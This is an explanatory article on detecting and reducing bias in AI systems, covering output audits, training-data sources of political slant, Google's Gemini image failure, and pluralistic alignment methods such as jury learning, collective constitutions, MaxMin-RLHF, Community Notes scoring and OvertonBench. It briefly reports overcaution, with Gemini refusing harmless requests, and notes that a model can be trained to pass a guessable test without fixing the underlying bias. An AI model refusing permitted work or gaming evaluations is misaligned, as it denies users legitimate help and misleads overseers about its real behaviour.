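# Handling bias in AI systems by balancing viewpoints and testing outputs

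## What is bias in an AI system, and why test outputs instead of judging intentions?

Bias in an AI system is a systematic tendency of its outputs to favour a viewpoint or a group without a reason relevant to the task. An output is whatever the system produces, such as a chat answer, a picture or a credit score. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes bias from random error, which may distort a single result but, unlike bias, balances out on average. Unpaid debts are a relevant reason for a lender's model to give someone a lower credit score, but a model that gives women lower scores than men with the same finances is biased.

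The two main forms of bias here are slant, which is bias toward one side of a political dispute, and unequal treatment of groups, which is bias for or against people of a certain sex, ethnicity, age and so on. They need different tests because a tester can often change only an applicant's sex and expect the same decision, whereas many political questions have no agreed correct answer to compare with.

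An early experiment shows the difference between slant and inconsistency. In *The politics of AI*, a 2023 commentary from the American think tank Brookings, researchers gave OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT pairs of opposite statements and allowed only "Support" or "Not support" as a reply. ChatGPT supported the statement that undocumented immigrants benefit American society and did not support its opposite. Its answers to pairs on abortion, single-payer healthcare, semi-automatic weapons and taxes on high incomes were also left-leaning. But it answered "Not support" both when told that a universal basic income would be good policy and when told that it would be bad policy. Anyone who tried only one of those two statements would have thought ChatGPT had a position. Single screenshots therefore prove little, so researchers use an output audit, a structured test that judges a system by what it produces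 for chosen inputs.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Nobody writes its answers or programs its opinions. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) likens building a model more to training a dog than to ordinary programming, and describes two stages. In pre-training, the model is trained to predict the next word in sentences like "instead of turning left, she turned ___", using a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. It learns grammar, facts and some of the biases in that text. The second stage, fine-tuning, is further training that changes how the model behaves. Human reviewers follow written guidelines to rate possible answers to example requests, and the model generalises from those ratings to requests that nobody foresaw. Researchers call everything after pre-training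 "post-training".

Developers often add an intermediate step. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that this adjustment approximates:

P_new(y|x) = P_old(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

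Here x is the request and y a possible answer. P_old is the probability of that answer before the adjustment, r is the reward, β sets how heavily the reward counts, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Because the formula multiplies the old probability by a reward term, a lean in either carries over into the finished model.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model reads before the user's first message, and a company can rewrite it without retraining the model. A model grader is a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria, which lets testers score far more answers than people could read. OpenAI used its model GPT-5 thinking as the grader in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and checked the scores against reference answers. Models also judge answers during training. In the January 2026 post that introduced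 a new constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic reports that Claude itself ranks possible responses for use in training later versions.

### Where bias can enter

Pre-training text is the most obvious possible source of a model's political bias. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open model families and used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents leaned either way. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. The researchers then compared the data's stance on eight policy issues with the stance of the models trained on it, and found an average correlation of 0.88. Most of the models already leaned the same way before any fine-tuning. However,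 each correlation rests on only eight points, and the researchers describe the link as an association. They did not test whether changing the data would change the models' stances.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested seven small open models before and after post-training, asking which of two countries in a dispute had acted more justifiably. They measured preference in log-odds, where zero means no preference and +3 means odds of roughly 20 to 1. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored −0.15 toward China before post-training, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral, and +2.91 after it. In six of the seven models, the score moved in the direction that the developer's home country would suggest, although this result is not rare enough to rule out chance (p = 0.125).

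The two studies disagree less than they seem to. One covers domestic policy and the other covers disputes between countries, and Bladon and Bent concede that their forced-choice test may not reveal preferences that an untuned model already has. Ceron and colleagues found the most lopsided data in a fine-tuning set, where left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one. Both studies are compatible with a lean that starts in the pretraining text and grows or changes direction in fine-tuning, so a developer who inspects only one stage can miss it.

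System prompts can reduce bias or increase it. When Bladon and Bent instructed Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its score on the main question fell from +3.09 to +1.37, a large drop that still left a clear preference. A badly chosen instruction can do harm just as quickly. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages after a change to its instructions. A model grader is also a trained model, so any bias it has will affect its scores.

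### The trouble with judging intentions

Outsiders cannot see a developer's intentions. In February 2023 OpenAI published part of its guidelines for reviewers, which told them not to favour any political group, and described any biases that still emerged as "bugs, not features". Two months later the Brookings researchers got their left-leaning replies. Readers could take this as an honest failure or as a sign that the guidelines were for show. They had no way to prove either, but they could enter the same statements and look at the replies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), about the company's public description of how its models should behave, notes that some of its commitments concern training intent and so go beyond directly measurable behaviour.

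Bias can also arise without anyone intending it. Christian and colleagues examined ten reward models that various developers had built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. One developer had built a reward model on each, using the same preference data. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". Across all ten, the Llama models ranked words about achievement relatively higher and the Gemma models ranked words about relationships relatively higher, a medium-sized effect (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The researchers traced the difference to the pre-trained models. The preference data cannot explain the difference between the one developer's two models, since both used the same data, and examining the developer's motives would not have revealed it.

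### The Gemini images of February 2024

Good intentions can produce bad outputs too. In one well-known case, Google added image generation to its chatbot Gemini at the start of February 2024, then switched off images of people about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to generate images of white people.

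Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google's users live all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably does not want to see just one ethnicity. Google therefore tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", where the request specifies the person ("a white veterinarian with a dog") or names a historical setting. The model also became far more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless requests.

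This case closely fits the definition of bias. There is no relevant reason to favour one ethnicity in a picture of someone walking a dog, so variety is the fair default. There is one in a picture of German soldiers of the Nazi period, but Gemini's pictures did not reflect it. The same tuning gave good results for the first request and false ones for the second.

Raghavan wrote that Google had wanted Gemini neither to refuse images of any group nor to create inaccurate ones. If that is true, a review of Google's aims would have approved the feature, while a few dozen test prompts naming a period, a place or an ethnicity would probably have exposed the fault before launch. In a note to staff, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that some responses had "shown bias" and called this completely unacceptable, without offering Google's intentions as an excuse (NPR report carried by Michigan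 Public, 2024).

### What outputs leave open

Still, Google needed more than the pictures to repair Gemini. A refusal to draw a white family looks the same whether it comes from excess caution or from a deliberate rule, and the two need different repairs. Bladon and Bent cannot tell from their results whether any laboratory intended its model to favor some countries over others or caused this by accident while tuning for helpfulness or harmlessness. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a study of one model's internal states during ethical reasoning, argues more generally that a test that scores cautious text cannot distinguish caution associated with content moderation from moral deliberation. Finding the cause takes an intervention, in which researchers alter something inside the model and observe whether its verdict changes.

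A test is also limited to the inputs and measures that its designers chose. OpenAI's 2025 test of political bias has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, began with US English and leaves out answers that draw on web search. Bladon and Bent's scenarios exclude Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where they expect the preferences of Chinese laboratories to be strongest. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which presents a method for auditing fairness with few queries, warns that a model can satisfy the chosen fairness measure and still cause substantial harm that the measure does not capture. A developer who can guess the test can also train a model to pass it without fixing the underlying problem.

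Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, looked for bias that ordinary output tests miss. They simulated judicial trials, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. The usual test swaps explicit words for gender or race in the input, but they changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They used a separate set of texts to find a direction in those numbers that tracks a concept such as gender. They then neutralised or deleted any open mention of gender in the test input. In the activations, they removed what remained along the gender direction, added it back in varying amounts, and recorded how the decision changed. The decisions depended substantially on protected attributes even where word-swapping had suggested little or no bias, since a model can infer gender from details correlated with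 it.

That result is strong evidence against shallow output tests, but weaker evidence against output tests in general. Cyberey and colleagues still measured a decision, and when they varied the input text in a different way, they confirmed risks that the first set of word swaps had missed. Their method also requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have for a closed product like ChatGPT.

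Intentions still matter for blame. A company that tunes a model to favour a party has done something worse than a company that overlooks a lean in its data, even if the two models give identical answers. US discrimination law likewise separates disparate treatment from disparate impact. Intentions also help with prediction, because a developer who wanted the slant has reason to bring it back after testing ends. Similarly, it helps to know why a model gives the outputs it does. As OpenAI observes in its 2026 account, a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in situations unlike those it trained on.

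Testers can also compare a system's outputs with its developer's stated intentions. Anthropic argues that publishing Claude's constitution lets people tell intended behaviours from unintended ones. In the same post, it asks readers to keep in mind the "gap between intention and reality", which testers can measure only by examining outputs.

### The cycle of testing and correction

Every output test depends on a standard. Someone has to decide which requests call for a range of people, or which positions on abortion a fair answer should include, and a team whose members think alike may not notice what it has left out. The Brookings commentary quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in 2023 stressed the need to avoid "groupthink" in San Francisco and in the AI field. The work therefore begins with gathering viewpoints, followed by testing the outputs, correcting any problems found,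 and testing again. Schwartz and colleagues recommend much the same process, in which developers evaluate and adjust their remedies for bias throughout development and assess them thoroughly again before release.

The repeat test matters because a correction can itself introduce a bias. Google tuned Gemini to avoid showing only one kind of person, and the tuning led to historically false pictures. In August 2024, Google announced that Gemini would again generate images of people, using a new image model, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clear product principles and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs. The company released the feature first to paying subscribers, in English, and said it would keep collecting their feedback before extending it to more users and languages.

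## How can an AI system be built to draw on several viewpoints?

Before developers gather viewpoints, they have to decide what the system should do with them. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three goals. Under Overton pluralism, a model sets out all the reasonable views on a question in one answer. Under steerable pluralism, it follows a view that the user requests, such as that of a religion or a school of philosophy. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer about as often as people in a particular population would. The first goal is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

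Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, illustrate the goals with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A model built for coverage would explain the case for a broad expansion, for an expansion with exemptions and for keeping current access. If the user tells a steerable model to put people with limited mobility first, it reasons from that priority throughout. And if 50%, 30% and 20% of residents hold the three positions, a model that matches the residents would choose them at about those rates over many runs. Wu and Bodhwani write the matching goal as

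P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer, and g is the reference population, the people whose views the system is supposed to represent. P_M is the probability that the model gives answer y, and P_H is the share of the reference population that gives it, which researchers have to estimate from a survey.

The choice of group, g, matters a lot. Wu and Bodhwani give an invented example of a population split into two equal groups. In the first, 80% of people prefer option A, and in the second, 20% do. A model reverses these preferences, picking A with probability 0.2 when it answers for the first group and 0.8 when it answers for the second. Overall, both the people and the model choose A half the time, so the error for the whole population is zero, but the error within each group is 0.6. A developer who checks only the overall average would miss that the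 model misrepresents both groups.

Each goal can also go wrong. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it, but people dispute where to draw that line. If developers count too many answers as reasonable, the model creates false balance by presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Steering a model with a broad label such as "conservative" can produce a stereotype. A model that matches a population will repeat that population's harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and nobody has settled which population a chatbot with users worldwide should match.

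The goals can also conflict, because a model that gives everyone the same balanced answer cannot also reproduce the spread of opinion in a population. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 contested yes-or-no questions to Meta's Llama 2 and sampled five answers to each. Before fine-tuning, the model's answers averaged 37 words, mostly took one side and varied from sample to sample. After fine-tuning, they averaged 412 words, mostly presented both sides and resembled each other much more. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and some of the gain in coverage may reflect the extra room in a longer answer.

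### Keeping raters' disagreements

Much of the trouble starts when developers combine the judgments of people who disagree. Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's users belong to one group and 20% to another. On a scale from 0 to 1, answer A satisfies the larger group 0.9 and the smaller group 0.1. Answer B satisfies them 0.7 and 0.6. The average satisfaction is

A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
B: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68

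A developer who maximises average satisfaction therefore picks A, while one who maximises the satisfaction of the worst-off group picks B, because the lowest group satisfaction is 0.6 under B and 0.1 under A. B would have the higher average only if the larger group made up less than about 71% of users, but group size does not affect the choice under the worst-off rule.

Ordinary reward training works with less information than this. Raters usually see two answers and choose one, which does not record how strongly they feel. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies the mathematics of voting to AI training, explain what the reward model then learns. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, it ranks answers by their Borda score, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule:

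Borda(y) = the average, over alternatives y′, of the probability that a random rater prefers y to y′

If A and B are the only candidates, A wins because 80% of raters prefer it. With many candidates, the rule favours compromise more than a plain majority vote does, since an answer that nearly everyone finds acceptable can beat one that a narrow majority loves. Critics say it favours bland answers for the same reason.

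Adding a paraphrase of one answer can also change which answer the rule picks, which matters because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. For example, if 60% of raters prefer A to B, A wins. But if the comparison also includes a paraphrase of B that every rater likes slightly less than B, then B wins, even though no one has changed their mind. A beats each rival 60% of the time, for an average score of 0.6, while B beats A 40% of the time and its paraphrase 100% of the time, for an average of 0.7. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before training, which erases the minority's choices.

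*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that keeps those choices. It was developed for classifiers that detect toxic comments, a task on which people often disagree. The system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black. The system repeatedly draws raters who fit that description, predicts their votes and combines them into a verdict. It can also compute the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict, which shows the developer how much the decision depends on who is on the jury. In the example with answers A and B, a jury drawn equally from both groups would give A an average of 0.5 and B 0.65.

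On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. The gain was largest for Black raters, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. Gordon and colleagues also tested a version that used only the raters' demographic groups, and its average error was 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals, which suggests that a demographic label should not be treated as a viewpoint.

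When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, those juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members that the original dataset had, and they changed 14% of the classifications. This effect is substantial, but it shows only that the choice of jury matters, not which jury is right. The method needs a large dataset that records who gave each label and personal details about them. It also predicts votes instead of collecting them, so raters can't object to wrong predictions. It may be harder to apply to chatbots, which can phrase an answer in countless ways, than to comments that are labeled either toxic or not.

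A simpler approach for chatbots is to change whose ratings count. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) borrows the idea of sortition, the selection of citizens by lot, and aims to make the raters behind the training data resemble US adults. This corrects a lopsided pool of raters, but it doesn't help a group that is a minority in the population itself. If 80% of people prefer answer A, an accurate sample still gives A the higher average rating.

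### Letting the public write the rules

Viewpoints can also enter through the written principles that guide training. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model judges candidate answers against a list of principles called a constitution, and developers train on those judgments. The developer normally writes the constitution, but Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had members of the public write one.

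They recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers had removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and demands that no constitution could meet. An algorithm then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. Each statement s received a score for group-aware consensus:

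GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

Multiplying the two shares gives a low score to any statement that one group rejects. If the satisfaction scores in the earlier example stood for shares of people who agree, A would get 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and B would get 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Both are below the cut-off of 0.723, so neither would have made it into the constitution. No statement could pass with less than 72% agreement in either group, and one with equal agreement in both groups needed about 85% in each.

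The researchers reworded the winning statements as instructions ("Choose the response that...") and trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity, on showing all sides and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well in language and mathematics.

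More surprisingly, its answers to survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions than the other model's, and this held for every political group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give an opinion. If so, the impartiality the public had asked for made the model less representative of the public's own views.

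*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". The consensus score partly addresses this, since the larger of the two opinion groups could not outvote the smaller. But the score protects only groups that the algorithm finds. If a religious minority made up 10% of each group and all its members opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and pass. The high cut-off also favours rules that few people dispute, which leaves the hard cases unresolved. Huang and colleagues did not tell the model what to do when two principles conflict. They also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, and their survey company could not balance the sample by race.

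They also did not directly measure whether the model obeys its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that how far such a model follows a specific principle "has yet to be investigated". The sortition study partly tests this. Its researchers generated 40 questions for each of the public constitution's 75 clauses and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rank the answers of competing models. A ranking can show which model fits a clause best, but even that model may fit it badly. A constitution also becomes outdated, because it records what one sample of people wanted in one year. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a process for continually revising the document, as a starting point for discussion.

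### Training for the worst-off group

The worst-off rule can be built into the training objective. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that training on a single reward must fall short for some people when groups want different things. The minimum shortfall is largest for small groups with unusual preferences, because it grows with ε × (1 − η), where ε measures how distinctive a group's preferences are and η is the group's share of the population.

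Their remedy gives each group its own reward model and then looks for the model behaviour π that solves

max over π of [ min over groups u of F_u(π) ]

where F_u is how well the behaviour serves group u, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Developers rarely know who belongs to which group, so the method has to work that out from the ratings. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to whichever one best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. After that, at every training step, the algorithm finds the group that the chatbot currently serves worst and adjusts the chatbot in that group's favour.

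In the experiments, with equal numbers of raters from two groups, a single reward model correctly predicted one group's choices 67% of the time and the other's 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance. A chatbot trained with the reward model from the unequal groups beat the untrained model in 55% of comparisons judged by the majority's preferences, but in only 45% judged by the minority's. With the worst-off rule, the figures were 57.5% for the majority and 60% for the minority.

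The minority seems to have gained without the majority losing anything, but the tests were easy. GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the results, on only 50 prompts. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text, and a review can easily be both. Preferences are harder to reconcile on abortion, where an answer that pleases one side more will often please the other less.

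The rule also gives great power to whichever group is hardest to please. Suppose the earlier example included a third group, made up of 1% of users, whose satisfaction is 0.2 with answer B and 0.25 with a new answer C. The worst-off rule would now pick C, even though everyone else's satisfaction with it is only 0.3. Someone has to decide which groups count, and raters with extreme or insincere preferences can exploit that decision. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also notes that training data often lack the raters' identities or group labels, which developers may need even to compute a fair average across groups. The clustering method doesn't need group labels, but it does need a record of which choices came from the same person.

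### Training for coverage

Worst-off training still ends with one compromise answer. To get a model that lays out the disagreement, developers can reward coverage directly. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, start from a large dataset of everyday situations, each with a list of perspectives on it. During training the model writes a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary, and receives a reward with two main parts:

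coverage = reference perspectives that the answer matches / all reference perspectives
uniqueness = distinct perspectives in the answer / all perspectives in the answer

Answers in the right format earn a small extra reward. Suppose the dataset lists eight perspectives on a situation and the model writes six, of which four match different entries and two say nearly the same thing. Its coverage is 4/8 and its uniqueness is 5/6. A second model, trained to recognise similar meanings, does the matching, and each perspective can match only one entry so that one vague sentence can't earn credit for several views.

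Coverage counts five times as much as uniqueness in the final reward, but the uniqueness term was still necessary. When the researchers removed it, the answers kept getting longer during training because the model padded its lists to pick up more matches. When they weighted the two terms equally, the model's coverage score fell from 54.6 to 43.7 on situations with five reference perspectives.

The trained models did well on the researchers' own test, which scores how far an answer implies the reference perspectives. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 21.0 out of 100 with an ordinary prompt, 27.3 when told to give several perspectives, and 47.2 after training. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when told to give several perspectives. But on OvertonBench, a separate coverage test based on human judgments, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained Qwen3-8B (0.441 to 0.428).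 So some of the trained model's advantage on the researchers' test probably comes from familiarity with the kind of list it was trained on.

An AI model wrote the original perspectives on the lists, and people only reviewed them afterwards. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these perspectives may lean toward the values of majority groups. A model trained this way is rewarded for covering the views on the list, but not for covering any others. In their survey, Wu and Bodhwani found four works that, under their criteria, measure coverage for a population as a whole, and none that measure it for particular countries or subgroups.

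### Combining models, or asking one model for both sides

Developers who cannot retrain a model can still add viewpoints when it answers a question. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system in which a large model draws on comments from six smaller ones. The researchers fine-tuned each small model on a different body of text, either news or social media posts from the left, the centre or the right. Each small model comments on the question, and the large model uses the comments in one of three ways. To cover the range of views, it summarises all the comments. To reflect a requested view, it picks the comment that best fits that view and bases its answer on it. To match the distribution of views in a population, it calculates answer probabilities from each comment and averages them, using weights such as the shares of Democrats, Republicans and independents among voters.

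The system raised coverage by 68.5% on average across six large models. It works with closed models, and a developer who finds a community missing can add a small model for it without retraining the rest. But every question requires running seven models instead of one, which takes more time and money. The six communities are also all political and drawn from media, so the large model has to supply any views that divide people along other lines.

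Most of that gain came with models that are now old. When Fu and colleagues rebuilt the system in 2026 with a newer model as the summariser, it scored 39.2 on their coverage test, the same as GPT-5.4 on its own with a suitable prompt. A developer with access to a strong model may no longer need the more complex system.

Pooling several general-purpose models does not guarantee variety either. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, compared five open models with people on creative tasks, such as thinking of uses for a rope or writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted a human response as covered if some model response was close to it in meaning. By the same measure, a second sample of people covered about 89% of the first sample's responses. Averaged over the models and settings, the models covered between 35% and 47%, depending on the task. Each model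 added to the pool increased coverage by less than the one before, and the full pool still covered less than the second human sample. The models were small and the tasks were not political, but the result suggests that models tend to miss the same ideas.

The easiest method is to prompt the model to present several sides, which needs no data or training. *Modular Pluralism* found that this often produced stiff "on one hand, on the other" answers, with unstable gains in coverage. Fu and colleagues' results show that it works better on stronger models, though even GPT-5.4 missed much of the reference list. A prompt can only draw out views that the model has already learned and recognizes as sides of the question.

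Some developers ask a model to play particular people, such as a retired farmer or a young city-dweller, instead of asking real people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested this with 640 personas, eight policy questions and six models. Every model's answers were 23 to 31 percentage points away from those of the real population. The researchers also made 110 comparisons between demographic groups, and the models got the direction of the real difference right in only 29 to 51 of them. This is close to the reversal that Wu and Bodhwani imagined, but it occurred in real output. Newer models were no better. GPT-6-sol was 31 points off, and the much older GPT-4.1-mini was 30. For now, developers still have to ask a group's members to find out what they think.

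### Ranking by agreement across divides

Community Notes, the fact-checking feature of the social network X, shows how to use people's ratings without letting the larger side win and without asking anyone which side they are on. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate them, and X publishes the notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm, which they developed when the network was still called Twitter. It predicts the rating that user u will give note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 unhelpful:

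r̂(u, n) = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The term μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient this rater is. The product f_u · f_n captures viewpoint. The algorithm gives every rater a position f_u and every note a position f_n on a line, and the product is positive when the two are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that votes vary a lot by viewpoint when a note's f_n is large in either direction. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after accounting for leniency and viewpoint. X publishes a note only if i_n is at least 0.40.

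The earlier example shows the effect. Suppose that A and B are notes, that μ is 0.2, that all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and that the two groups sit at +1 and −1 on the line. These values reproduce the satisfaction scores:

A: 0.2 + 0.30 ± 0.40, which gives 0.9 and 0.1
B: 0.2 + 0.45 ± 0.05, which gives 0.7 and 0.6

Note A gets most of its support from one side and has an i_n of 0.30, so it stays hidden. Note B has an i_n of 0.45 and appears, even though A has the higher average rating.

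In practice nobody tells the algorithm where people sit. It finds all the values at once, by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values:

Σ (r − r̂)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the algorithm attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can. A note gets a high helpfulness score, i_n, only when raters at different points on the line like it. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same penalties and threshold, so the core of the design has stayed the same.

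Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm in surveys of Twitter users. People who saw notes it had selected were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes selected because at least 84% of raters had called them helpful. Democrats rated the algorithm's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by the other methods, and Republicans rated them about 10 points more helpful. In a later survey, though, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful. The researchers worked for Twitter, but the code and data are public, so others can rerun the algorithm.

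The penalty on i_n makes it harder for a few friends to vote a bad note through, but it also holds back good notes until enough people have rated them, and the post may do harm in the meantime. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty works as if every note began with about nine "unhelpful" ratings. Of 529,847 notes that met every condition except the 0.40 threshold, the paper found that 33.7% would pass if they received more ratings of the same quality.

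The algorithm also accounts for only one divide. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still places people on a single line, officially "to avoid overfitting" (mistaking noise for a pattern). If that line mostly separates left from right, a note can appear to have support from both sides even when religious and secular people on each side disagree about it.

The formula works for any statements that people rate. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that replaced "helpful" with "agree" and used the score to find statements that both sides accepted. A developer could rank a chatbot's draft answers the same way. The method suits cases where the system must give one answer, but it conflicts with coverage because it gives low scores to statements that one side strongly supports and the other rejects.

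## Do balanced answers cover what people think, and do opposing sides accept them?

A balanced answer can leave out views that many people hold, or include them and still seem unfair to one side. Researchers check for omissions by asking people whether an answer represents their own view, and for unfairness by asking people on each side of a dispute whether they approve of the answer. The results of the two checks sometimes differ, and some of the answers that readers find most neutral may cover the fewest views.

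### How OvertonBench measures coverage

Fu and colleagues rewarded their models for matching lists of perspectives that an AI model had written. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, gathered the views from people instead. Their test, OvertonBench, has 60 questions. Fifteen are about American political disputes such as tariffs, gun control and the death penalty. The other 45 are about values in everyday life, such as whether piracy is theft and whether children should look after their parents in old age.

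The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States and matched them to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant received three of the questions at random. For each question, they wrote a short statement of their view, then read answers from eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer represented their perspective. They also voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

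The researchers used those votes to group people who voted alike, and treated each group as holding one viewpoint. They did the grouping with an algorithm adapted from Polis, a tool for large online consultations. They ran it with many settings and, for each question, kept the grouping that separated people most cleanly, rather than setting the number of groups in advance. On average, participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from outside it, so the groups' views differ in substance but overlap a good deal.

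A model covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give its answer an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented". The coverage of model M on question x is then

coverage(M, x) = viewpoints on x that M's answer covers / all viewpoints on x

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of participants who hold it.

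On gun control, the votes produced six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them: support for stricter laws to reduce violence, held by about 61% of participants, and a mixed position that accepted some regulation but affirmed gun rights, held by about 5%. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, unweighted and about 0.66 when each viewpoint is weighted by its share of participants. The other seven models covered none of the six.

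Those seven answers may have mentioned stricter laws and still scored zero, because the threshold is hard to meet, especially for a large group whose members react differently to the same text. For example, if seven of ten people who share a view rate an answer 5 and the other three rate it 1, the average is 3.8, so the view counts as missing even though seven people feel fully represented.

Very small groups cause a different problem. Each question had only about 60 participants, and the algorithm divided them into as many as 19 groups. On a question about Russia as an ally, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight viewpoints, for a coverage of 0.50, but only 6.8% of participants held those four viewpoints, or about one person for each. Developers need to see both the unweighted and weighted scores, because the unweighted score counts one person's unusual opinion as much as the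 majority's, while a model can leave out minority viewpoints and lose little of its weighted score.

### What the models scored

Adjusted for question difficulty, the scores ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 to just over 0.41 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. A typical answer therefore represented about two-fifths of the viewpoints. Most differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance, and only Gemma 3 scored significantly below the average.

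Poole-Dayan and colleagues also pooled the models' answers, counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight covered it. This raised the score to 0.687, so nearly a third of the viewpoints were missing from every answer. Yang and colleagues found a similar limit when they pooled models on creative tasks.

The models did not simply favour majorities over minorities. A hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have a weighted score of 0.524. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.530, and the other seven models scored below 0.524. Those seven often failed to satisfy the largest group, not only the smaller ones.

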